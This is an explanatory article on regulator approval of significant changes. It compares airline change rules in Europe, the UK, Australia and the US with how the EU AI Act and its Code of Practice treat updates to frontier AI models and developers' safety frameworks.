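# Regulator approval of significant changes: aviation's rules and updates to frontier AI models and safety frameworks

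## What a regulator can do when a company changes something

Change approval is a practice in safety regulation in which a company must get its regulator's agreement before changing something the regulator has already permitted. Airlines need their aviation authority's approval for certain changes to their organisation and may make others after giving notice. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models who follow the European Union's code of practice for such models assess their own updates and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but do not need its approval. It is unsettled which of these updates, if any, a regulator should have to approve before release.

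Changes matter to regulators because an approval rests on an examination of the company at one moment. An air operator certificate, the authority's permission to run specified kinds of commercial flights, is based on the aircraft, managers and procedures the company had when the authority examined it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that writes common standards for aviation, requires states to confirm that an organisation meets the requirements before it uses a certificate, and to keep checking afterwards through inspections and audits. Both duties are in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the latest revision of its safety management standards.

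Inspections come at intervals, though, and a company can change considerably between them. Suppose an airline gets its certificate with six small aircraft on domestic routes. A year later it has long-haul aircraft, a new head of maintenance and a contractor doing the training its own staff used to do. It holds the same certificate, but nobody has checked whether it would still pass the original examination.

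A rule on changes closes that gap by requiring a smaller version of the original review whenever something important changes. Under *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule for British airlines, the airline applies before the change takes place. The authority can then determine whether the airline still complies and, if necessary, amend its air operator certificate (AOC).

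### From approval to record-keeping

Regulators have five main ways to respond to a change. They differ in when the regulator learns of the change and whether the company has to wait.

Prior approval is the strictest option. The company may not make the change until the regulator formally agrees, and silence does not count as agreement. In Australian aviation law, a change that needs this approval is called a *significant change*, a term that also fits the equivalent category elsewhere. Prior approval lets somebody outside the company examine the change before it exposes anyone to a new risk. But every applicant has to wait, even when its change is harmless, and the regulator needs enough competent staff to judge every application. Without them, applications are delayed or approved without real scrutiny.

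Under selective review, the company notifies the regulator of every relevant change and waits while the regulator chooses which ones to examine. Only the chosen changes must then wait for a decision. If the regulator chooses badly, a dangerous change can go ahead after notification alone. ICAO has pushed national authorities to prioritise their inspection work in a similar way. Directing inspections and audits towards the areas of greatest safety concern used to be a recommendation in Annex 19, and the 2025 amendment makes it a standard.

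With advance notice, the company tells the regulator about a change before making it, but does not wait for agreement. The protection this gives depends on how long the notice period is and what the regulator may do during it. Three weeks' notice with a power to object is close to selective review. If the company only sends an email the day before the change, the regulator learns little more than whom to contact.

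With later notice, the company tells the regulator after the change has happened, which is sometimes the only option. In *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, the UK CAA advises that airlines should notify it of unforeseen changes at the earliest opportunity. A manager resigning without warning would be an example. Later notice suits changes that the company can undo. It is much less suitable when a developer publishes an AI model's files for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

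Under the least strict option, the company documents the change and keeps the records ready for inspection. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose AI models already have a similar duty to draw up and maintain technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it to the AI Office on request. Records let a regulator reconstruct what a company did, which is most useful after something has gone wrong, but the regulator has to know what to ask for.

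Regulators can mix these responses. In FPS Mobility and Transport's *GDF14 Guidance 2*, the Belgian transport ministry's scheme for aerodromes, three of them stand side by side:

- European aerodrome regulation fixes the list of changes that need prior approval, and the aerodrome applies two months before the decision.
- For a further group, which the ministry defines by risk and by impact on the aerodrome, the aerodrome gives notice before the change and a three-week review period follows.
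- For all other changes within the scheme, notice afterwards is enough.

Whether something counts as a change under the scheme at all depends on its effect on the obligations of the certificate and on whether a procedure in the aerodrome manual already covers it.

Belgium thus sorts changes both by a list in law and by risk, and each method has a weakness. The list is predictable, and a company cannot argue that a listed change should be exempt, but the people who write it have to foresee which changes will be dangerous. Sorting by risk can catch a change nobody foresaw, but it leaves more room for error, and for self-interest where the company does the sorting.

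Approval lets the regulator decide whether and when a change goes ahead, but the company remains responsible for the result. In a note to Annex 19, ICAO states that nothing in the annex is meant to transfer the responsibilities of the airline or other provider to the state. A developer could likewise be responsible for harm from a model that a regulator had approved, even if neither had foreseen the harm.

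### Airlines, aircraft and management of change

Aviation authorities supervise changes to aircraft and changes to organisations, such as airlines, maintenance firms and airports. An aircraft's design has its own certificate, held by the organisation responsible for the design. Changes to an organisation can be hard to see from outside. Under the UK CAA's *CAMO.A.130 Changes to the organisation*, for example, firms that manage the airworthiness of aircraft need approval to alter the reporting lines between certain senior staff and the accountable manager, even though this does not alter any aircraft.

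An organisation's safety management system (SMS) matters most here. ICAO defines an SMS as a systematic approach to managing safety, with the necessary structures, accountability, responsibilities, policies and procedures. A company uses it to find out what could go wrong in its operation, decide what to do about it, and check that the measures work. ICAO requires an SMS of international airlines, the maintenance organisations that serve them, aircraft designers and manufacturers, air traffic services, certified airports and some training organisations. The four components of the framework are policy, objectives and resources; risk management; safety assurance; and safety promotion.

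Management of change is part of safety assurance. The one-sentence standard requires the provider to develop and maintain a process to identify changes that may affect the level of safety risk of its products or services, and to identify and manage the risks that may arise from those changes. The wording has not changed since ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 1 to Annex 19* (2016). The standard does not list changes or set a threshold of importance, and it gives the regulator no role in individual changes. Requirements for prior approval come from additional rules set by national and European authorities.

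The regulator assesses the process an airline uses to judge its own changes, even when it never sees a particular change. Under Annex 19 an airline must make its safety management system (SMS) acceptable to the state that oversees it, and that state must periodically assess the system. ICAO also expects closer contact in future. In its impact assessment for the 2025 amendment, it allows providers one to two years to update their management of change to reflect coordination with the state. The same amendment, which applies from 26 November 2026, adds a recommendation that states manage the risks of their own changes, such as reorganising the authority.

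SKYbrary's *Management of Change* (2025), an article in an online reference on aviation safety, gives a fuller account of how a company should do this. Change is the normal condition of an aviation organisation, since companies expand, contract and bring in equipment and procedures all the time. A change may introduce a new hazard, or it may leave an existing safeguard less suitable or less effective than it was. In weighing a change, the company considers:

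- how critical the equipment or activity is to safe operation
- how stable the system and its surroundings are
- how critical systems have performed in the past.

The surroundings count even where the company controls none of them, as with a shift in the economy or in the weather.

SKYbrary also warns that small changes can accumulate until a company's description of its system is no longer accurate. An SMS starts from that description, and the company uses it to analyse hazards. The remedy is to review the description and the hazard analysis periodically, even when no change is planned. A regulator who sees only large changes will miss this drift, and so will one who receives every small change but reviews each in isolation.

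National and regional authorities, not ICAO, certify airlines. Several of these authorities compare their practice in the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG). SM ICG's *Change Management at the State Level* (2022) lists the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the United States Federal Aviation Administration, Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the British CAA among the group's members. ICAO takes part as an observer.

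### Models, frameworks and the AI Office

AI developers, too, have a product (the model) and an organisation, and both change. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) consultation on guidelines, treats a model as general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Act has extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, including the most advanced ones.

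A model can change in several ways while keeping its name. The developer may replace its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, or adjust them through further training to teach a skill or discourage a behaviour. The developer may connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that a system that used to write text can now act on other computers. The developer may also change the filters, refusals, monitoring and access limits that safeguard against harmful use, or allow more computing power for each answer, which lets the model work longer and solve some problems it would otherwise fail.

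A rule that covered only new weights would not apply to changes in a model's tools, safeguards or computing power. The AI Act partly allows for such changes. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a further model as posing systemic risk, its criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, and its access to tools.

The closest thing in AI to an SMS is the framework, a document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits the severe risks of its models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, uses the name Safety and Security Framework. An airline's SMS has to satisfy the state, but a developer approves its framework through its own governance, and the Code gives the AI Office no power to approve it. An airline also usually flies aircraft that another company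 designed, whereas a frontier developer commonly designs a model and runs it for customers, and can change it for all of them at once.

General-purpose models do not need approval before they reach the European market. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a provider should estimate the computing power a large training run will use before starting it, and notify the Commission if the estimate meets the Act's threshold. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the Act's heavier duties continue to apply, but the provider still does not need permission to release the model. A model counts as placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU.

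Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. The AI Office also expects them to collaborate informally with its technical staff, as SCL reports in *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, according to the encyclopaedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

When an airline changes something, the authority asks whether its certificate still fits the company. An AI model has no certificate, but a change can make the developer's own risk assessment out of date. Developers who sign the Code justify that assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report and must keep it current.

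People who want a firmer or a looser hold on such changes can take one of three positions:

- **Approval:** a developer should obtain the regulator's formal agreement before it releases a significant change to a frontier model.
- **Notice:** a developer should assess its own changes and tell the regulator about them, without having to wait for its agreement.
- **Selective review:** the regulator should approve the developer's procedure for handling changes, receive notice of every relevant change, and choose which ones to examine before they go ahead.

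## Which changes an airline may not make without approval

The EU rule on which changes an airline must have approved is ORO.GEN.130, part of the EU's regulation on air operations. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026), which consolidates the regulation and its guidance, contains the current EU text. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. The main difference is that British airlines apply to the CAA, while EU airlines apply to the "competent authority", usually that of their home state. Separate rules cover changes to aircraft design and changes to air traffic services. For air traffic services, the authority chooses which changes to review.

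In the text that the UK CAA publishes, prior approval applies to any change affecting:

- the scope of the airline's certificate, or its operations specifications
- two elements of its management system, which ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) and (a)(2) define.

### The certificate and the management system

Operations specifications are the schedule to the certificate that sets out what the airline may do with a given aircraft model. The form in EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, a proposal to amend the EU rules, has spaces for the aircraft model, types of operation, geographical area and special limitations. It also has yes-or-no boxes for specific approvals, such as carrying dangerous goods, landing in low visibility or flying twin-engined aircraft far from a suitable airport. An airline that moves from flying small aircraft on domestic routes to long-haul flying changes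 several of these entries and has to apply for approval.

An airline can list its aircraft registrations in its operations specifications or in its operations manual, the book of procedures its crews follow. If the registrations are in the manual, the airline may be able to add another aircraft of a model it already flies without changing the specifications.

The rule on management systems is narrower than it first appears. ORO.GEN.200(a) divides the system, which includes the airline's safety management, into seven elements, and ORO.GEN.130 singles out only two of them for approval. EASA's draft restates all seven:

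| Element | What the airline must have | Does ORO.GEN.130(a)(2) require prior approval to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) Responsibility | Clear lines of responsibility and accountability, including the accountable manager's direct accountability for safety | Yes |
| (a)(2) Safety policy | A description of the airline's overall philosophies and principles on safety | Yes |
| (a)(3) Risk management | Ways to identify hazards, evaluate them, manage the risks and verify that the measures work | No |
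| (a)(4) Staff | Trained and competent personnel | No |
| (a)(5) Documentation | A record of the key processes, including the procedure for amending it | No |
| (a)(6) Compliance monitoring | A function that checks compliance and reports its findings to the accountable manager | No |
| (a)(7) Other requirements | Whatever other parts of the rules add | No |

The accountable manager is the executive who answers to the authority for the whole operation. The rule contains no reason for requiring approval of changes to responsibility and policy but only notice of the rest. A plausible reason is that responsibility and policy determine who may accept a risk and on what principles, and rarely change, whereas an airline adjusts its training and risk assessments all the time.

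The elements that an airline can change without prior approval are still important. For example, EASA suggests that an airline keep a register of hazards that rates each risk before and after the airline acts on it. If the airline changed the rating scale so that more risks counted as acceptable, the change would fall under risk management, and the airline would normally only have to notify the regulator. European law is therefore a weak precedent for requiring an AI developer to get approval for every edit to its safety framework.

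A single change can affect both an element that needs prior approval and one that does not. For example, EASA's guidance gives the manager in charge of compliance monitoring direct access to the accountable manager. If an airline put the compliance monitoring manager under the head of flight operations instead, the change would affect compliance monitoring, which does not need prior approval, but it would also change a line of responsibility, so the airline would have to apply for approval.

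Some changes to the other elements need approval under a different rule. The clearest case is staff training, which ORO.GEN.130(a)(2) leaves out. Airlines still need approval for their flight crew and cabin crew training programmes.

### The checklist

These further approvals are scattered across the regulation, so the CAA collects them in a checklist, *GM1 ORO.GEN.130(b) Changes related to an AOC holder*, which is expressly not exhaustive. The EU has an equivalent. The British checklist has had 20 entries since 30 October 2025, when the CAA added the method an airline uses to set its weather limits for take-off and landing.

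Most entries on the list concern flying rather than management. Airlines need approval for leasing agreements, dangerous goods training and the minimum equipment list, which states what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. They also need approval for some operations with thinner safety margins, including short landings, steep approaches, and flights by single-engined turbine aircraft at night or in cloud.

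Several entries require approval of a method rather than of each use of it. Once the regulator approves an airline's method for calculating minimum flight altitudes, the airline's dispatchers can apply it to new routes without asking again. The same goes for fuel planning. This keeps prior approval workable in a business that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

Another entry combines approval with notice. An airline may let another operator use one of the aircraft on its certificate, for instance for training flights. Under EASA's draft, the airline first gets approval for a procedure that makes clear which operator controls each flight and how the aircraft is returned. It then agrees with the authority on how and how often to report the transfers, and the authority does not have to approve each one.

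The checklist also includes "procedures regarding items to be notified to the CAA". An airline can make many changes just by notifying the CAA, but it needs approval to change the notification procedure. For firms that manage the airworthiness of aircraft, the UK CAA's rule itself requires approval for changes to this procedure and to certain named managers.

### Applying, waiting and giving notice

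Under UK CAA guidance, an airline that needs its certificate amended should apply at least 30 days before the change. For example, an airline that wants to start long-haul flights on 1 June should apply by 2 May. An airline should also inform the CAA at least 20 days before a planned change of its safety manager or of any manager it must nominate to run an area such as flight operations.

The 30-day minimum applies only to the airline. The rule on how the authority handles changes, the CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes*, sets no deadline for its decision. An airline that applies on the last recommended day could still be waiting on 1 June, unable to start the new flights.

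While the change is under way, the authority sets the conditions under which the airline may operate, unless it decides that the certificate needs to be suspended. For instance, it could restrict a new aircraft type to a few routes until the crews have more experience. The authority approves the change once it is satisfied that the airline complies with the rules, which is not quite the same as finding that the change is safe.

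If an airline makes a change without the approval it needs, the CAA must suspend, limit or revoke its certificate. It may also take other enforcement measures.

The airline manages all other changes, and notifies the authority of them, under a procedure the authority has approved. If a change amends the operations manual, the airline must send the amendment to the authority before it takes effect. The authority then checks the information for compliance. If it finds a breach, it tells the airline and asks for further changes, with heavier consequences for a serious breach.

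EASA's draft distinguishes two levels of breach:

- Level 1 is a significant breach that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight safety. The authority must act immediately to prohibit or limit the activity.
- Level 2 is a lesser breach that could lower safety. The airline initially gets up to three months to correct it.

Notice in Europe is therefore a real check, although a bad change could be in operation while the authority is still reading about it.

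An airline that handles changes well can also get lighter supervision. The authority normally plans its inspections and audits over a cycle of up to 24 months. Under EASA's draft, it may extend the cycle to 36 months if the airline has, among other things, shown "full control over all changes" and had no level 1 findings. It may extend the cycle to 48 months if the airline also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance.

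The same draft would rewrite the paragraph on applications in ORO.GEN.130, mainly to update its references to EU law. The proposed text omits the sentences that forbid the airline to make a change before formal approval and require it to follow the authority's conditions. The airline would still need approval, and the two protected categories would not change.

### Australia's three tests

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) also divides changes into those that need approval and those that need notice, but it relies more on the airline's own judgement. Each air transport operator describes its organisation and procedures in an exposition, a set of documents that CASA approves. The exposition must include the operator's process for making changes, and an operator that makes a change without following that process commits an offence.

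Regulation 119.020 defines a significant change as one that meets any of three tests. CASA's guidance to the industry, *Management of change for air transport and aerial work operators* (2025), explains the tests.

One test is a fixed list. It includes changes to:

- the main operating base
- the key personnel, meaning the chief executive, the head of flying operations, the head of training and checking, and the safety manager
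- the people authorised to stand in for them
- the formal reporting lines of key personnel
- the process for making changes
- the kinds of operation (passenger, cargo or medical transport)
- the area or routes
- the aircraft, if the operator introduces certain types or models or starts using a foreign-registered aircraft.

A change is also significant if it needs approval under another regulation. For example, an operator that wants to carry cargo where it obstructs an emergency exit has to apply for permission, so the change is significant. Replacing an existing approval with an identical one is not a significant change.

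The remaining test catches changes that the list leaves out. A change is significant if it does not maintain or improve aviation safety, or is not likely to. The operator has to assess this itself, and must apply for approval unless it can conclude that safety will probably be at least as good as before. CASA recommends that operators keep a written record of their reasons, since without one they could not prove that they had followed their own process.

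Other features of the system, however, encourage operators to treat changes as non-significant. According to CASA, an operator pays a fee for approval of a significant change but none for notifying a non-significant one. CASA's 2026 consultation *Proposed flight operations miscellaneous amendments* states that an operator may give notice well after it has made a non-significant change. An operator that wrongly treats a change as non-significant therefore saves money and time, and CASA may not learn of the mistake until the change has been in effect for a while.

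The fixed list avoids that problem, but it can be too broad. It originally covered any new aircraft type or model. Before the rules took effect, operators complained that this was too restrictive and burdensome. CASA agreed, exempted them from that item and substituted narrower criteria. The consultation proposes to write those criteria into the regulation.

Under the new criteria, whether an operator needs approval to add a different aircraft depends roughly on whether its pilots need further training. An operator flying the Boeing 737-400 needs approval to introduce the 737-800, because pilots must be trained in the differences. An operator flying the Airbus A320 can add the larger A321 without approval. Going from a Cessna 310 to a Cessna 404 is not a significant change, but going from a Cessna 404 to a King Air 90 is, because the King Air is a turbine aircraft that needs its own training.

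The way an operator writes its exposition can also affect which changes count as significant. If the exposition lists individual routes, each new route is a significant change. If it describes a geographical area, a new route inside that area normally needs no approval. CASA suggests that an exposition that describes an area also contain the procedures the operator will use to start flying to a new destination there, which CASA would then approve in advance.

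The need for prior approval can ground an airline when someone in a key post leaves suddenly. CASA gives the example of a company that replaces its head of flying operations, Sally, with Bill, and does not list her as someone who can stand in for him. Bill then leaves without warning, and the chief executive wants Sally back. Although she did the job until recently, the company has to stop flying until CASA approves her return. Had it listed her as a stand-in, it could have put her straight into the post and applied for approval within seven days. Operators of aerial work, such as carrying loads beneath a helicopter, can appoint even somebody who is not on the list and apply within three days.

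Any modification to the change process itself is significant, however small and even if it would improve safety. CASA calls the process a key foundation of its system. It determines how the operator classifies every other change, so an operator that could loosen it just by notifying CASA could then make other changes without CASA seeing them and without breaking any rule.

A tidy process does not guarantee that people will notice what a change involves. In one of CASA's examples, an employee asks to correct an out-of-date telephone number in the exposition and suggests that this needs no risk assessment. The head of flying operations sees that the number is wrong because somebody new is in charge of crew rosters. A check then shows that the new person never completed the induction process. The operator had missed a non-trivial staffing change that lay behind the trivial correction.

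### Two cases from CASA

CASA's guidance works through two fictional cases in more detail. In the first, Sample Aviation flies workers to a mine twice a week in a single King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft. Its three staff are two pilots, one of whom is also the chief executive, and an office coordinator. The mine wants many more flights, so the chief executive plans for a second King Air, twelve flights a week and twelve more staff, seven of them pilots.

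The company would have five times as many staff and six times as many flights, yet no item on the fixed list applies. The base, area and kind of operation stay the same, and the second aircraft is the same type and model as the first. The chief executive remains head of flying operations and of training and checking, so the key personnel do not change.

The remaining test is safety. The chief executive recognises that the current procedures work because both pilots know the aircraft and the local area, and that they may fail with a large group of newcomers. The company therefore has to update its exposition before it expands. CASA accepts that the expansion may then be non-significant, in which case notice is enough, but if the new procedures are not in place in time, the expansion is significant and needs approval.

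The answer gives the company a reason to fix its procedures first. It also lets the company count its planned safeguards when it decides whether the regulator needs to look at the change. Under a similar test for AI models, a developer could add a new filter to a more capable model, judge that the two together are no riskier than the previous model, and release it by notifying the regulator, without seeking approval. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the safeguards work, which is what a regulator would most want to check.

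Another weakness is that the chief executive, who holds three of the four key posts, also decides that one person can still do all three jobs after the expansion makes them harder. CASA acknowledges that the same person often proposes and approves a change in small companies, and here it recommends reviewing the workload after the expansion. If the chief executive has misjudged the workload, the review will show this only once the extra flights are running.

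In the second case, CASA does examine the change, and it disagrees with the operator. A company hires a flight operations manager, who reports to the head of flying operations and takes over some of that person's duties. Immediately afterwards, the company's safety manager resigns, and the company decides to make the new recruit safety manager as well.

The airline classifies the safety manager's appointment as significant, which is correct because that position is on the fixed list. It treats the new flight operations post as non-significant and intends only to notify CASA, but CASA's assessors reclassify the post as a significant change because it alters the formal reporting lines of key personnel.

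They then reject the application because the candidate has no relevant experience as a safety manager and the company has not documented any of its change process. The company has not considered that the candidate, as safety manager, might have to investigate the head of flying operations while reporting to that person in the other job. CASA also asks whether one person has enough time for both roles.

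The reclassification is less clear-cut than the rejection. Elsewhere in the guidance, CASA limits the item on reporting lines to the functions that the regulations describe. The new manager was to take over only duties that the company had added itself, so the operator could reasonably have concluded that the post fell outside the list. CASA does not explain why that reading was wrong.

The case also shows that a review can depend on chance. CASA reviewed the new post because the application for a safety manager arrived with it. If the old safety manager had stayed, CASA would have received only a notice of the new post, possibly after the recruit had started work.

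### The United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the SMS in Part 5 of its rules. Part 5 is much less strict about changes to the SMS than the European or Australian rules. Airlines' operations specifications come under other parts, so Part 5 does not determine what an American airline may do with its aircraft.

Under eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, the government's online edition, an airline must apply its risk management process whenever it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops operational procedures. It must also do so when its own monitoring reveals a new hazard or a safeguard that does not work. The process has four steps:

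1. The airline analyses the system, including its purpose, operating environment, staff, equipment and connections to other systems.
2. It identifies the hazards.
3. It assesses the risk from each hazard and designs controls where necessary.
4. Before putting a control in place, it evaluates whether the risk will be acceptable with that control.

The airline decides which risks are acceptable. It must specify which levels of management may accept a risk, and its accountable executive keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. Part 5 does not require the airline to get the FAA's approval for a change to its SMS or to notify the FAA of one. The airline must give the FAA, on request, the information and data that show its SMS meets the requirements.

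The FAA (2025) likewise tells its inspectors that the organisation is responsible for managing its risks, and that a well-integrated SMS reduces failures when a company introduces new or revised processes.

The change in rating scale described earlier illustrates the difference. A European airline would notify the authority, which would check the new scale against the rules. An Australian operator would have to apply for approval if the scale were part of its change process, and otherwise judge whether the change was likely to reduce safety. An American airline could adopt the scale without telling the FAA, which might learn of the change later by asking for the data.

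Part 5 requires the FAA's approval at one point. A company that holds both the design certificate and the production certificate for an aircraft must submit its plan for introducing an SMS to the FAA for approval. Part 5 does not require approval for later changes to the system. Once the system is running, the manufacturer must send the FAA a summary of its employees' confidential safety reports every six months.

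## What AI rules require when a model or framework changes

The AI Act does not require a developer to apply to a regulator before changing a model, whereas ORO.GEN.130 requires an airline to apply before making certain changes. Instead, developers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce that risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns this duty into procedures and deadlines. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, each with numbered measures that describe what signatories "will" do.

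According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories besides xAI, but the eight that are no longer listed were not frontier developers.

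The chapter applies only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk. Developers that have not signed have the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that they meet them. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

### When a changed model is still the same model

Some of the Code's deadlines differ for new and updated models, so it matters whether a changed model counts as new. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the same developer does to a model, before or after release, as part of that one model's lifecycle, starting with its large pre-training run. Pre-training is the main round of training, on a huge body of data, that gives a model its general abilities.

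This covers further training as well as techniques such as distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reads the guidelines the same way, saying that later development by the original provider is "never a new model". Under this reading, a developer that sells three versions under different names in a year, all built on one pre-training run, has updated one model twice.

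The European Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps), the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

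A company whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold takes on a provider's duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. But the threshold measures only training, so a company can connect the model to new tools or let it compute for longer on each answer without crossing it, however much more the model can do.

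Article 52 of the Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers whose estimate falls short should keep counting training compute throughout the model's life, because later training can push the total over the threshold. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

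The Commission does not accept that a model falls outside the systemic-risk category because its developer has added safeguards or plans to. CASA, by contrast, lets an operator count its new procedures when deciding whether an expansion is a significant change.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them.

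### Changes to the framework

Measure 1.1 lists what a framework must contain. The developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached, states who in the company is responsible for which risks, and describes how it will update the framework.

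The framework also sets the points at which the developer will run lighter tests on a model between full assessments. Under Measure 1.2 these trigger points can depend on time, on the amount of training, or on changes such as new tools or more computing power per answer. The tests may be automated, and they do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the developer tests more widely or carries out the full assessment, which has four steps:

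1. It identifies the systemic risks from the model.
2. It analyses each of them.
3. It decides whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Under Measure 1.3, the developer must reassess the framework itself every 12 months, counted from the release of the model, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it is no longer following the framework properly. The Code gives three examples of such grounds: an upcoming change in how the developer builds models that could make the risks unacceptable, a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one, and a change in the risks of an existing model, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective.

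The assessment covers whether the framework suits the models the developer has now and expects to have over the next 12 months. It also covers whether the developer has kept to the framework, and must record each departure and the reason for it. If further departures are likely, the developer draws up a plan to prevent them. The developer then updates the framework if necessary, without undue delay, and adds a changelog with a version number and date that explains how and why the framework changed.

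Under Measure 1.4, the developer gives the AI Office access to the unredacted framework and every update within five business days of confirming each. The measure does not mention the assessment, so a developer that broke its framework but did not need to rewrite it would record the breach without having to send that record to the AI Office. It would have to produce the record on request, because Measure 10.1 covers the key decisions in its risk management.

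A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a new model on the market, so the AI Office should have the text about a week before release. The Code sets no waiting period for updates between releases, so the developer can apply a new version as soon as it has confirmed it. The procedure is the same whether an update adds or removes a safeguard, although every version must be at least state of the art.

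A developer can rewrite the part of its framework that covers how changes are handled, including who has to agree to an update, and send the AI Office the new version. British airlines and Australian operators, by contrast, need approval to alter their equivalent procedures.

### Changes to the model

Under Measure 7.2, the developer explains in detail in its Model Report why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, and with what safety margin. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which this argument would fail. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without expert help, and state that the argument would fail if the model did so in any test.

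Measure 7.6 requires a new version of the report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions of failure has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially, or will, through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
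- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Something else suggests that the assessment was materially wrong, such as the discovery of a much better test.

The second example covers changes that don't alter the model's weights. Any change on CASA's fixed list is significant, but a change on this list does not by itself make an update compulsory. The developer must still judge whether the change undermines its argument, and the word "materially" leaves it room to conclude that the change does not.

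How quickly the developer must act depends on the cause. If it learns of an incident or a better test, it has a reasonable amount of time to update the report. If it deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new report and the full assessment before releasing the change, and under Measure 4.2 it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. These requirements are the closest the Code comes to prior approval.

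For the assessment, the developer may reuse any earlier work that still fits the model. Its report to the AI Office must contain all the test results that matter for the risks, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. An official could use that comparison to see how much the developer's case depends on its safeguards.

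Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test the model in a full assessment, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The evaluators report their findings but cannot stop a release.

Under Measure 7.5, the developer must also report developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a more efficient way of training, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Under Measure 7.3, it must describe in broad terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This gives the AI Office some advance warning of changes, but not enough detail to examine any of them.

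### Routine updates and "similarly safe" models

If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, even if it has not noticed a material change. Measure 7.6 lets the developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

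Appendix 2.2 defines this category by comparison with a safe reference model. A developer may treat its model as similarly safe or safer, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
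- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

A cheaper, weaker version of a model that has already been fully assessed is a typical candidate. For such a model, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates, does not need external evaluators, and does not have to publish a summary of its report. The developer must still explain in the Model Report how the model meets the conditions, so the AI Office can check the comparison.

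The reference model must have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. Models released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as references without the Code's assessment, provided that the developer knows them well and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to apply the Code in full to the model that relied on it.

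Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to EUbusiness. Since the Commission counts later versions by the same developer as the same model, a developer could argue that an old model keeps the later deadline even after a large upgrade. The argument is weaker for signatories, who have promised to follow the Code.

### Who confirms an update

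The Code's delivery deadlines run from the moment an update is "confirmed", which means approved by the company rather than the regulator. The glossary defines the term as having received "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and these procedures are the company's own. Under Measure 1.1, the developer describes in its framework how it will determine that an update is confirmed, and the AI Office gets access only after confirmation.

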